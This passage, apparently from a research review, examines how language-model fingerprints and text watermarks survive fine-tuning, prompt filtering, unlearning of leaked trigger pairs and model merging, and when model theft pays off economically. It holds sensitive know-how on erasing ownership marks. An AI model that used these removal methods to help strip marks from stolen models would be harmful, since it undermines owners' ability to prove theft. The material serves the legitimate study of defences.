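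These rates slightly overstate the thief's success, because the owner doesn't need every fingerprint to work. In the Chain & Hash test the model carried 128 fingerprints, so if 5% survived, the owner would still see about six matches. Whether six matches prove anything depends on how often an innocent model uses those words somewhere in its answers. Accepting the words anywhere in an answer makes the fingerprint harder to suppress but weakens the evidence.

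Nasery and colleagues also describe a trade-off, at least for fingerprints that rely on memorised replies. Making a fingerprint's probability less conspicuous makes it harder for the server to detect, but easier for ordinary fine-tuning to erase.

The domain-specific watermark performed best, and the owner could strengthen the evidence by asking more questions. However, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that when the chosen domain was French, the watermark raised perplexity on French stories from 4.63 to 28.27, a loss of quality that the original tests had missed.

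All of this helps only a thief who keeps the model file private and offers access through a service. The fingerprints are still in the parameters, so an owner who obtains the file can run the model without the thief's filters. Anyone can do the same if the thief publishes the model for download.

### When some of the secret prompts leak

An owner who proves a claim in public has to reveal at least one prompt and its reply. A thief can also learn some of these pairs from an insider. This knowledge falls between knowing the scheme and having the whole trigger set.

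Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, tested fine-tuning on fingerprints that the owner finds in a finished model rather than training them in. The owner searches for a short string of text that makes the model pick one particular wrong answer when placed before a multiple-choice question. Copies of the model tend to make the same mistake, while unrelated models usually don't. In two other versions, the owner spreads the string over four or eight places in the question.

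The researchers then gave the thief half of the prompts and fine-tuned the model on them, mixed with ordinary questions. With enough training, the success rate of the leaked fingerprints fell to 0%. At least 70% of the unleaked ones still worked when the string was in four pieces, and at least 80% when it was in eight. About 40% of the unsplit version's unleaked fingerprints stopped producing the owner's option, compared with 17% to 18% for the scattered versions.

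Each of these fingerprints has only four possible answers, so unrelated models matched between 10% and 31% of them on average, depending on the protected model. If ten fingerprints stay secret and an unrelated model has a 30% chance of matching each one, it will match seven or more about 1% of the time. Seven matches would therefore be useful evidence, though much weaker than two matches out of ten when the answers are random words.

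*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar result for a fingerprint that compares how two models process a set of probe texts. The thief knew the whole procedure and trained the model to look different on 200 probes they chose. The similarity on those probes fell almost to its minimum of −1, but on the owner's private probes it stayed above the threshold of 0.5.

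Trained-in fingerprints can be much more vulnerable when a prompt-reply pair leaks. When Xiong and colleagues trained models to unlearn a single leaked pair, the success rate of the older schemes they tested, including Instructional Fingerprinting, dropped sharply within the first few rounds. They attribute this to the simple mapping from prompts to replies. If all the prompts lead to the same reply, training the model not to give that reply to one prompt probably weakens the others too. The shared reply that protects Instructional Fingerprinting against ordinary fine-tuning would then make it easier to remove once a pair is public.

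So an owner should keep some fingerprints in reserve. Nasery and colleagues recommend making them independent of one another, since a reserve helps little if losing one fingerprint means losing them all.

### New schemes and the thieves they assume

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to prove ownership even when the thief controls the service and may have seen earlier court cases. They keep part of the secret outside the model. A trusted registration authority generates a key, which determines a small network called the encoder. The encoder turns ordinary sentences into coded strings, and the owner fine-tunes the model to recover the sentences from the strings. To check a suspect model, a judge sends it a coded string and measures how closely the reply resembles the original sentence. Partial matches count, and an error-correcting code reverses some of the changes that a thief makes to the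 output.

In the team's tests, all iSeal fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, unlearning of one leaked pair, and edits to the replies, such as deleting or replacing words. The scheme lowered scores on a standard language test by one to three points for three models, but by nine points for Mistral-7B.

The judge and the registry must be honest and keep the encoder secret, which seems reasonable for a lawsuit, but most owners have no such judge or registry today. The cryptographic argument is weaker than it sounds. The proof shows that every part of the coded string depends on every part of the sentence, but it treats the encoder as linear, as it was in most of the experiments, and anyone who collects enough pairs of sentences and coded strings can solve a linear code with ordinary algebra. A thief who runs the service can collect these pairs, because they see each coded string the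 judge sends and the stolen model decodes it. The encoder therefore stays secret only while checks are rare.

The coded prompts are also strings of hexadecimal digits, which don't look like anything a customer would type. The input filter that defeated ProFLingo and RoFL would probably catch them. The judge would then get refusals, which are suspicious but don't match any fingerprint.

Cui and colleagues paid more attention to the prompt. Their fingerprints consist of real words, and their prompts have an average perplexity of 96, compared with 1,302 for garbled prompts and 89 for ordinary instructions. Language-identification programs flagged about 4% of the finished prompts as mixed or in the wrong language, compared with 3% of natural questions, so it would be hard to filter out the fingerprint prompts.

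However, their thief is weaker than the one in Nasery and colleagues' experiments. This thief may know that a fingerprint exists but not what form it takes, and may modify the model and filter prompts, but isn't assumed to block suspicious replies. Yet the owner's check requires the reply to begin with preset words, and that kind of check is the easiest to evade by blocking replies. Blocking defeated FPEdit, which also edits the parameters directly. Now that the design is public, a thief who serves only English-speaking customers could also refuse questions in the languages the fingerprint uses.

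*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the thief knows the general design of the fingerprint but not its details. In its scheme, PROSE, the owner picks a subject, such as mathematics, and a few secret patterns of meaning, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The owner then fine-tunes the model to build the last sentence of its answers on that subject around one of these patterns. The wording and grammar can vary, so there is no fixed reply to block, and the owner can test for the fingerprint with ordinary mathematics questions that no filter would single out. The owner asks 100 of them and claims the model if more than 22 answers show a pattern, a threshold chosen so that at most one innocent model in 1,000 would be claimed. The check succeeded in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested, including further fine-tuning.

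This is the most realistic of the three threat models for a thief who runs a service. But the evidence comes from the designers, who assume the thief doesn't know which patterns to look for. A thief who guessed the subject could try retraining the model to end its mathematics answers differently, without knowing the patterns.

### Compared with image classifiers

Removing a fingerprint takes about as many examples as the image-classifier attacks that need the least data, but those examples are a far smaller share of the owner's training data. Lu and colleagues' thief had 1,000 labelled photographs, or 2% of the training set. MEraser used 900 conversations on Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens. If a conversation is 500 tokens long, the thief's data is less than a millionth of the owner's. The conversations came from a public collection, so the thief has no labels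 to buy. The assumption that a thief with enough data to remove a mark could have trained the model alone fails here.

Part of the reason is that the thief doesn't have to reteach the model its main task, as Chen and colleagues' thief partly did. A fingerprint is a narrow addition to a model that already writes well, and a short run of training can break it while preserving most of that ability. The losses with Instructional Fingerprinting show that removal can still do more damage. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. Among Cui and colleagues' Qwen models, the largest kept its fingerprints best, so fingerprints could survive better in much larger models.

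Knowing the fingerprinting scheme seems to help a thief more than it did with trigger sets in image classifiers, mostly because it tells the thief whether to interfere with prompts or replies. It matters less for fine-tuning. MEraser used the same approach on three schemes, although the right strength depended on the scheme. None of these teams ran a paired test like Lee and colleagues', so the size of the advantage is unknown.

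## Fine-tuning and the watermark in a language model's text

An owner can check a fingerprint only by asking the model the secret question. Someone who has a suspicious essay but doesn't know which program wrote it needs a watermark in the text itself. Several schemes watermark the text of open-weight models by making them slightly more likely to use certain words in everything they write. The people who erase this watermark are often honest users who fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work without knowing it is watermarked.

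### How a slight preference adds up

In the best-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding token pick out a quarter of the vocabulary, the "green list", before the model writes each token. The scheme then raises the scores of the green tokens a little. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so readers notice nothing. A detector with the key can rebuild the list at every position and count the green tokens. For a passage of T tokens, G of them green, it computes

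z = (G − 0.25 · T) / √(T · 0.25 · 0.75)

A 200-token text written without the key has about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the watermark raises the green share to 40%, the count is about 80 and z is 4.9, which almost never happens by chance. In a 20-token text, the same share gives 8 green tokens instead of 5, and an unmarked text has at least 8 about one time in ten.

Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, or detection rate for short. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of texts that the model didn't write, and measure the share of the model's own texts that it flags. In the example, the threshold would be about 65 green tokens. The detection rate rises sharply with passage length. For one marked 3-billion-parameter model, *OpenMarkX* reports detection rates of 30% on 25 tokens, 71.5% on 50 and 93.5% on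 100.

A company that runs its model as a service can add the preference while the model writes. Anyone who downloads the model can skip that step, so the owner has to build the preference into the parameters. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate the original's word probabilities after the green-list rule has changed them. Other schemes edit the parameters directly. Christ and colleagues' mark and OpenStamp both change the last layer, and OpenStamp uses the context to select one of 254 green lists. GaussMark adds random noise to some of the weights and later tests whether a text fits that noise.

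### What ordinary training does

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested the distilled watermark on Llama-2-7B and found that further training on ordinary web text removed it. The paper did not solve this problem, but suggested that the method could still suit chat models, which users are less likely to train further.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran a broader test on the same model. They watermarked it in five ways, fine-tuned it on either general web text or mathematics problems with solutions, and had it continue 100 news-like texts by 200 tokens each. The table gives detection rates after fine-tuning that updated every parameter, at a 5% false positive rate, which is a looser standard than usual.

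| Mark | Before | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Maths, 500 steps | Maths, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green lists | 99% | 35% | 22% | 75% | 55% |
| The same, limited to parameters that earlier fine-tuning had changed less | 99% | 34% | 22% | 87% | 69% |
| Distilled secret number sequence | 81% | 9% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Christ and colleagues | 98% | 24% | 23% | 67% | 51% |
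| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 29% | 69% | 66% |

The runs on web text were short. Each step used 32 pieces of 512 tokens, so 500 steps cover about 8 million tokens and 2,500 steps about 41 million, compared with the two trillion Meta trained the model on. Most of the watermark loss happened in the first 500 steps, while the learning rate was still climbing to its peak of 0.00001.

Fine-tuning did not worsen the text as measured by perplexity, which fell from 6.6 to 5.5 for the green-list model over the longer web-text run. Compressing the model harmed the watermarks much less than fine-tuning did. Setting half of the parameters to zero left the distilled green lists at 98% or more, probably because pruning methods try to preserve a model's outputs, and the watermark is part of those outputs.

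The marks probably fade so quickly because fine-tuning on ordinary text corrects the model's skewed word frequencies at every word, as it can with Christ and colleagues' mark. An experiment in *OpenMarkX* supports this explanation. Fine-tuning a marked Llama-3-8B on ordinary text made the mark undetectable in most passages, while fine-tuning it on text with the mark preserved it.

A different kind of mark can survive fine-tuning. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, hid an invented fact in training data so that the data's owner could later show that a model had used it. They trained OLMo-7B on 100 million further tokens, including 1,000 documents about a "Heritage Pie" from Argentina, and then tuned it to answer trivia questions. To test whether the model remembered the invented facts, they compared how unlikely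 it rated them with how unlikely it rated 1,000 variants, such as a pie from France. The score was −5.4 before the tuning and −4.6 after it, and a score of −1.7 or lower is significant. The trivia questions contained no evidence about the invented pie, so they did not correct what the model had learned about it. But this was a single short tuning run, and the mark is closer to a fingerprint than to a text watermark, since the owner has to ask the model about the pie.

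### General text and the user's own task

In Gloaguen and colleagues' table, watermarks survive training on mathematics better than training on web text. The comparison overstates their durability, because the team measured both on news-like text. When the team tested the maths-tuned models on school mathematics questions instead, none of the watermarks lasted. This test is more realistic, since people who tune a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

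Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They distilled a green-list watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using English, German, mathematics and code, then fine-tuned versions of the model for mathematics, German and French. Detection rates fell from about 98% before fine-tuning to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the tuning and between 28% and 40% on other text. This was a chat model, so chat models do not appear to be safe from this problem.

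Bakshi and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned watermarked models to follow instructions. They trained for one pass over Alpaca (roughly 400 steps at their batch size), then measured detection on news-like text and on answers to a separate set of instructions. These are the detection rates for Llama-2-7B.

| Mark | News-like text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green lists | 95.2% | 9.0% |
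| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Christ and colleagues | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |

On a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's detection rate was 99.8% on news-like text and 45.4% on answers. An owner who checked only news-like text would think the mark was intact, even though most answers users get from the tuned model would pass as unmarked.

Forgetting may not explain the whole gap. Bakshi and colleagues give no detection rate for answers to instructions before the tuning, and some kinds of text are hard to watermark even without tuning. On Python code, where the rules of the language leave little choice of words, the detector recognised only 13% to 20% of passages from untuned models with distilled green lists, though at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Scharff and colleagues did measure detection before tuning and found a rate of about 96% on mathematics, so the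 later drop came from the training.

The method of fine-tuning also matters. Bakshi and colleagues trained only a LoRA add-on, and in the instruction run they left the last layer unchanged. Christ and colleagues' watermark and OpenStamp are both in that layer, so the run was an easy test for them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, 2,500 steps of LoRA on mathematics left the distilled green lists at 99% on news-like text, versus 55% when training changed every parameter. On web text, the figures were 52% with LoRA and 22% with full training.

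In a longer test, Bakshi and colleagues trained four marked models on web text for 2,500 steps, again with LoRA but now including the last layer. Each step used 48 pieces of 512 tokens, for a total of about 61 million tokens, 1.5 times as many as in Gloaguen and colleagues' longest run. All four marks weakened steadily, and OpenStamp remained the strongest. The team published the decline as curves, without final rates. OpenStamp's lead is probably real, but a user who updates every parameter would likely weaken the marks more.

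### Marks trained to last

OpenMark, the scheme proposed in *OpenMarkX*, tries to make the watermark withstand later fine-tuning. The owner trains the language model together with a small network that chooses which words to favour, instead of fixing the green lists beforehand, so that the model can learn the preferences easily. The owner also estimates the direction in which fine-tuning on text that avoids the favoured words would push the parameters, and trains the model so that a step in that direction does little harm to the watermark. Gan and colleagues' defence for image classifiers uses much the same idea.

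With the defence, the watermark's detection rate on Llama-3-8B started at 92%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered it to 54.3% after 300 steps, 40.5% after 900 and 16.9% after 1,500. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems lowered it to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500, roughly double the rates for the best older scheme in the comparison (22% and 8%). Even with the defence, the watermark was no longer detected in most passages after 1,500 steps, when the text's perplexity was 3.6, the same as that of the original model without a watermark.

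A low detection rate could also mean that the mark had changed form and the old detector no longer recognised it. *OpenMarkX* checks this by retraining the detector to fit the tuned model after the 1,500 steps on mathematics. The rate rose only from 17% to 29%, so most of the signal had gone. The paper also compares the direction of the fine-tuning with the direction that erases the mark. After 300 steps, the cosine of the angle between them was only 0.0048, but that is about 440 times what a random direction would give. So only a small part of the change to the parameters worked against the mark, but it was enough to remove most of the signal.

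Embedding a watermark with more training text helps it survive fine-tuning, up to a point. When the OpenMark team raised the amount of text used for embedding from 32 million to 160 million tokens, the detection rate after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics rose from 29% to 72%, at a 5% false positive rate. But perplexity also rose from 4.0 to 5.3, a noticeable increase for a model that started at 3.6. Gloaguen and colleagues embedded a watermark in GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million, and the detection rate after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text was 63% instead of 47%. The benefit levelled off after roughly 1.4 billion tokens, and some of the longer runs did slightly worse.

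Gloaguen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 from random parameters on only marked text. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, its detection rate on general text was still 91%, compared with 81% for the model that had learned the mark late but from the same number of tokens. They suspect that a model that has never seen unmarked text doesn't generalize what it learns from mathematics to other subjects. The approach is attractive, but training a large model this way is expensive, and they didn't report how well the mark survived on mathematics itself.

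*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthens GaussMark by using its detection score as a reward during further training, with a second term that preserves the text's quality. They report that the mark remained robust under the attacks they evaluated on open-weight models. The method still needs independent testing.

### What a faded mark can still prove

A detection rate of 16.9% is nearly useless for judging a single essay, because the detector misses about five essays out of six. But an owner who suspects that a rival's service runs on their model can collect as many passages as they like. In 100 passages, a model like the tuned OpenMark one would trigger the detector about 17 times, and an unrelated model about once. The chance of an unrelated model triggering it seven or more times is less than 1 in 10,000, so the mark can still be strong evidence of copying even when it can't reliably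 identify individual texts.

This calculation needs varied passages, because repeated phrases would count the same evidence twice. It also needs a false-positive rate that is 1% for the text in question. *OpenMarkX* reports rates of 1.06% on human writing, 1.28% on text from the unmarked original and 0.82% on text from another company's model, all close enough. The rate is less reliable for OpenStamp. Its score compares the probabilities that two particular models give to a text, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source. The owner would have to check the threshold again on models similar to the suspect's.

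GaussMark avoids the difficulty. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, its detector computes

score = (key · gradient) / (σ · |gradient|)

The key is the noise that the owner added to the weights, σ is the size of that noise, and the gradient is the direction in which moving the original weights would make the text more probable. If the text's writer had no access to the key or the marked model, the score follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the text is about. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false positives. As with Adi and colleagues' random labels, this guarantee comes from the owner's random draw and requires no assumptions about innocent models.

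### Larger models and deliberate removal

The models these teams fine-tuned, apart from the unnamed ones in *MarkTune*, have at most about 8 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger, and nobody has shown whether size affects how well a watermark survives. No run went much beyond 60 million tokens, and the OpenMark rates were still falling when the Alpaca run ended. Gloaguen and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of example text. It might affect a watermark quite differently, since the model would no longer learn from the training data how often each word occurs in ordinary writing.

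Most of these experiments imitate users who aren't trying to remove anything, so someone who is trying should do at least as well by training for longer. A person who has the unmarked original doesn't need to train, and can instead merge the two models by averaging their parameters. With equal weights, this cut the detection rate for distilled green lists from 99% to 50% at 5% false positives. Honest users also erase marks by accident this way, and Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They propose training the mark on blends of the marked and unmarked models, which raised detection after one common kind of merging by an average of 25 percentage points. OpenStamp can be used only if the owner never releases the original.

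Bakshi and colleagues tested a drastic removal method in which they replaced the last layer with random numbers and trained it again. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model, so this is a poor way to remove the mark. But the experiment is a weak test of what a determined attacker could do, because ordinary fine-tuning from the marked parameters does so much damage with a hundredth of the text.

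## When stealing a model is cheaper than training one

Chen et al. and Lukas et al. limit the attacker's data because someone with as much data as the owner could train a good model and would have little reason to steal one. An attacker with much less data can train only a poor model, and so has a reason to steal a better one and remove its watermark.

The argument compares costs, and an inequality makes its assumptions easier to see. Stealing a model pays if

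V · g + K > R

Here g is the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points, over a model that the thief trains from scratch on the same data. V is the money each point earns, and K is the training cost the thief saves. R is the cost of obtaining the file plus the expected cost of being caught. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on g shrinking towards zero as the thief's data grows and on K being too small to matter. Their experiments measure g, and other studies give figures for K.

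### How much accuracy a stolen copy adds

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers from random parameters on only the thief's labelled photographs. These classifiers had no contact with the owner's model and so can't carry its watermark, which makes them what an honest competitor with the same data would get. The table compares them with stolen copies after plain fine-tuning had removed the overlaid-text watermark.

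| Task | Thief's share of the data | Trained from scratch | Stolen copy after removal | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 87.40% | 92.12% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91.45% | 93.08% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 93.01% | 93.52% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 56.72% | 68.88% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 68.18% | 72.58% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 71.71% | 74.23% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet32 | 10% | 36.06% | 51.05% | 15.0 |
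| ImageNet32 | 30% | 47.83% | 56.87% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet32 | 50% | 53.58% | 58.76% | 5.2 |

As the argument predicts, the gain from stealing the model shrinks on all three tasks as the thief's data grows. With 80% of the data, the gain is only half a point on CIFAR-10, and few companies would risk a lawsuit for that, but it is still 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. The other three watermarks in the study gave similar gains at 80%, from 0.7 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.9 to 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

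The gain doesn't vanish, probably because the owner trained the stolen model on the whole collection, including the 20% that the thief lacks. In these experiments the thief's photographs were always a subset of the owner's. A real competitor would usually have its own photographs, and a stolen copy fine-tuned on them would learn from both collections. The gain for a thief with plenty of data may therefore be larger than the table shows.

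Removing the watermark from a stolen model takes about a quarter to a third of the labelled data needed to train an equally good model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a stolen model on 10,000 labelled photographs gave 92.12% accuracy. By interpolation between the from-scratch results, training a new model to that accuracy would take about 31,000. The corresponding figures are 10,000 and roughly 28,000 on CIFAR-100, and about 64,000 and 245,000 on ImageNet32.

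Over a wide range of dataset sizes, then, a thief has enough data to remove a trigger-set watermark and still has a good reason to steal. On CIFAR-10 the range extends from 20% of the data, or less, to somewhere between 50% and 80%. The range is wider on the two harder tasks.

Lukas and colleagues' rule that the thief has labels for at most a third of the data is rather generous on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' from-scratch classifier lost 3.6 points there with 30% of the data, which is within Lukas and colleagues' five-point allowance. With the same share, it lost 11.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.4 on ImageNet32, so a thief working within the limit has a real motive to steal a model for those harder tasks.

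### Copying the answers instead of the file

A competitor without labels has a third option, extraction, which requires only the ability to query the model, not a stolen file. Companies have accused competitors of extracting their language models on a large scale.

Lukas and colleagues measured how many unlabelled pictures an attacker needs to make a copy whose accuracy is within five points of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, a copy that started from random parameters needed about 20,000 pictures, or 40% of the training set. Starting from a public model trained for another purpose cut that to about 5,000. On ImageNet, the attacker needed at least 500,000 pictures, also about 40% of the training set. Starting from a public model didn't reduce that number, but it cut the training time to about a quarter.

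Extraction from random parameters needs fewer labels than honest training, but not fewer pictures. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to within five points of the marked one with roughly 12,000 labelled photographs, whereas extraction took another team 20,000 unlabelled ones. The two teams used different networks, so the comparison is rough. Extraction may not save much time either. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on a traffic-sign classifier with an attacker who had 5,000 training pictures. Extraction took about 13% less time than training from scratch on the whole dataset, not counting the queries.

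The pictures also have to suit the task. Lukas and colleagues tried extraction by training a randomly initialised copy on pictures from Open Images, a general photo collection. The copy never reached a high accuracy on ImageNet, and almost all the watermarks carried over on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, training new classifiers only on downloaded pictures that the marked model had labelled. They also fine-tuned the stolen copy on the same pictures.

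| Task | Source of the downloaded pictures | New model trained on the answers | Stolen copy fine-tuned on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 89.86% | 92.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 58.07% | 70.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 | 62.44% | 68.27% |
| ImageNet32 (first 500 categories) | Other 500 categories | 21.77% | 54.37% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much the parameters help someone who could otherwise only send queries. It is under three points for the easy task and more than 32 for the hardest. On a hard task, a competitor without suitable pictures can't get far by copying the model's answers, so the parameters are much more valuable.

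On CIFAR-10, by contrast, extraction weakens the motive for theft even among competitors who have no labels. A model trained on 100,000 downloaded pictures and answers from the owner's model reached 89.86% accuracy, compared with 87.40% for one trained honestly on 10,000 labelled photographs.

### What computing power costs

Chen and colleagues assume that the thief can afford the computing, and they don't estimate its cost. That is reasonable for the classifiers in these experiments. Lukas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in about 100 hours on a single GPU rented at $0.43 an hour, for a total of about $43. Extraction that started from a public model took 23 hours and cost about $10. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier took an hour.

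At these prices, K is close to zero. Lukas and colleagues say that computing costs are unlikely to deter an attacker, and they criticise schemes that claim security only against attackers with limited computing power. This criticism applies to Adi and colleagues' time-based definition of an unremovable mark. For an ImageNet classifier, such a guarantee means the thief must spend about $43. Guo and colleagues base their version of the motive argument entirely on computing costs. They say that removal must be much cheaper than training, or the attacker would train their own model. For small classifiers, both costs are too low for the difference to affect the attacker's choice.

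For large language models computing is a major expense, and a simple formula shows why fine-tuning a stolen one costs so little. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so

cost = 6 · N · T · (price per operation)

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies the formula to a model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens of text. It assumes that a GPU costs $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, which gives about $26,000.

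As a rough estimate at the same prices, training Llama-2-7B on its two trillion tokens would cost about $280,000. Gloaguen and colleagues' longest run on web text, which left a distilled watermark hard to detect, would cost about $6. Since N is the same for both, the ratio of the costs equals the ratio of the amounts of text, about 49,000 to one.

Developers also report that most of the cost is in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text. Post-training, which turns the result into an assistant, is much cheaper. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that one model took about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, including 4,000 hours and about €8,000 for all the post-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 32 billion parameters that occupied 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days, which they estimate cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

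| Model | Whole training | Later fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (estimated from the formula) | $280,000 | $6 for 41 million tokens of web text | 49,000 |
| EngGPT2 | €500,000 | €8,000 for all post-training | 60 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | $2.75 million | $18,000 for one supervised fine-tuning run | 150 |

The $18,000 is based on the team's description of a run on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, at the same $2 per GPU-hour. The last two rows overstate what a thief would have to pay, because they are for making a good assistant, which takes far more text than the removal experiments used.

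Ettinger and colleagues released their whole training mix of about six trillion tokens, along with the code, so anyone can download enough data to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Training one would still cost $2.75 million, and stealing a copy saves nearly all of that. Chen and colleagues' standard for image classifiers, under which someone with enough data to train a model has little reason to steal one, therefore doesn't fit this case.

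Stealing a small language model saves little money. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a model with about 2 billion parameters for less than $5,090, using roughly 22,500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards. Few companies would commit a crime to save that much. The title compares the model with Qwen2-1.5B, which dates from 2024, so a small model trained at this price is about two years behind the best of its size. Frontier models cost far more to train. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates of the most expensive training run to date, which have grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

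### Failed experiments and know-how

A thief saves more than the cost of the final training run. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one, and their $2.75 million figure excludes that work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

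| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates are uncertain because the companies don't publish the cost of individual runs. One MiniMax video model, which accounts for about 40% of that company's estimated training spending, could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, the final run accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies. If OpenAI's ratio is typical, leading developers spend about nine dollars on other research computing for each dollar they spend on final training.

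A thief saves less than those nine dollars compared with honest competitors, because they don't have to repeat every failed experiment either. They can read publications, study the behaviour of rival models, or just learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The cost of stealing a model should therefore be compared with the cost of catching up, which lies somewhere between the cost of the final run and the leader's whole research budget.

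Staff are also a large expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models, and hardware for 47% to 67%. Boenisch lists know-how among the things that make a model valuable, and Lu and colleagues describe a thief who may lack data, computing power or expertise. Someone who has the training data but lacks skilled staff therefore still has a motive to steal a model.

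Theft doesn't reduce the cost of running the model afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals cover much more than training. A thief who wants to serve a large model to many customers needs a lot of hardware, and could use some of it to train a model. This limits K somewhat for the richest thieves, though they would still save months of work and avoid the risk that their own model turns out worse.

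### A different task

A company may also steal a model to use as a starting point for a different task, for which it has its own, smaller dataset. In Chen and colleagues' STL-10 test, training from scratch gave an accuracy of only 66.15%. The cleaned copies of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 classifiers did about 17 and 23 points better, the largest gains in the study. The thief gained this much even with all the labelled data for the task, because that dataset was small and the stolen model had been trained on a much larger one.

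Training from scratch is the wrong baseline here, though. Developers with a small dataset usually start from a free public model, which many websites offer, according to Lukas and colleagues. They cite work in which models pre-trained on up to 300 million pictures learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per category. A public model of that quality would probably give the STL-10 company most of what it could get from theft. Chen and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison, so their 23 points measure the value of pre-training in general and are weak evidence of the value of stealing.

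The same objection applies to language models, since anyone can download a capable open-weight one. Theft then saves only the cost of improving the best free model to match the stolen one, which is less than the cost of training from scratch. For an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the saving may be nothing. Olmo 3 was released with its data and code, which further weakens the motive for stealing a model of similar quality. Theft makes more sense when the target is much better than any free model.

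### Speed, access and private data

In a market where new models are out of date within months, a company with plenty of data and money might still steal a model to save time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about eight weeks from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version, even with the recipe already worked out. A thief has a working model on the first day, and fine-tuning adds hours or days.

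Boenisch names two further motives that don't depend on the thief's data. A thief may want unlimited use of a model without paying for each query, or may want its parameters to prepare attacks on the owner's service, such as images the classifier will get wrong. A model the thief trained separately would be less useful for predicting the mistakes of the owner's model, however good it was. But this second kind of thief may never show the copy to anyone, and Boenisch notes that a secretly used copy is likely to stay undiscovered. Such thieves have little reason to remove the watermark, so they matter less when judging how well it resists fine-tuning.

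The argument that a thief with enough data would train their own model fails most clearly when the original was trained on private data. Suppose that a hospital group trains a classifier on ten years of its own scans, with diagnoses that doctors confirmed later. A rival with a million public photographs has plenty of data but still can't build this model. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* makes the same point about extraction, noting that for some tasks even unlabelled pictures of the right kind are expensive or impossible to collect. Whether a thief's data is enough depends much more on what they want the model to do than on the size of the collection.

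Private data also makes the watermark harder to remove, because the thief has no scans to repair the damage from a high learning rate. Removal is therefore hardest for the thief with the strongest motive to steal, at least with plain fine-tuning.

A specialised ability in a language model might be easier to keep, because a short run of training on ordinary text can break a fingerprint while leaving most of the model as it was. The removal experiments mostly measured general skills, such as answering standard questions, so they provide little evidence about specialised ones. This is worth testing, for instance by training a model on private documents, removing the fingerprint with public text, and then asking the model about the documents.

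### When having the data removes the motive

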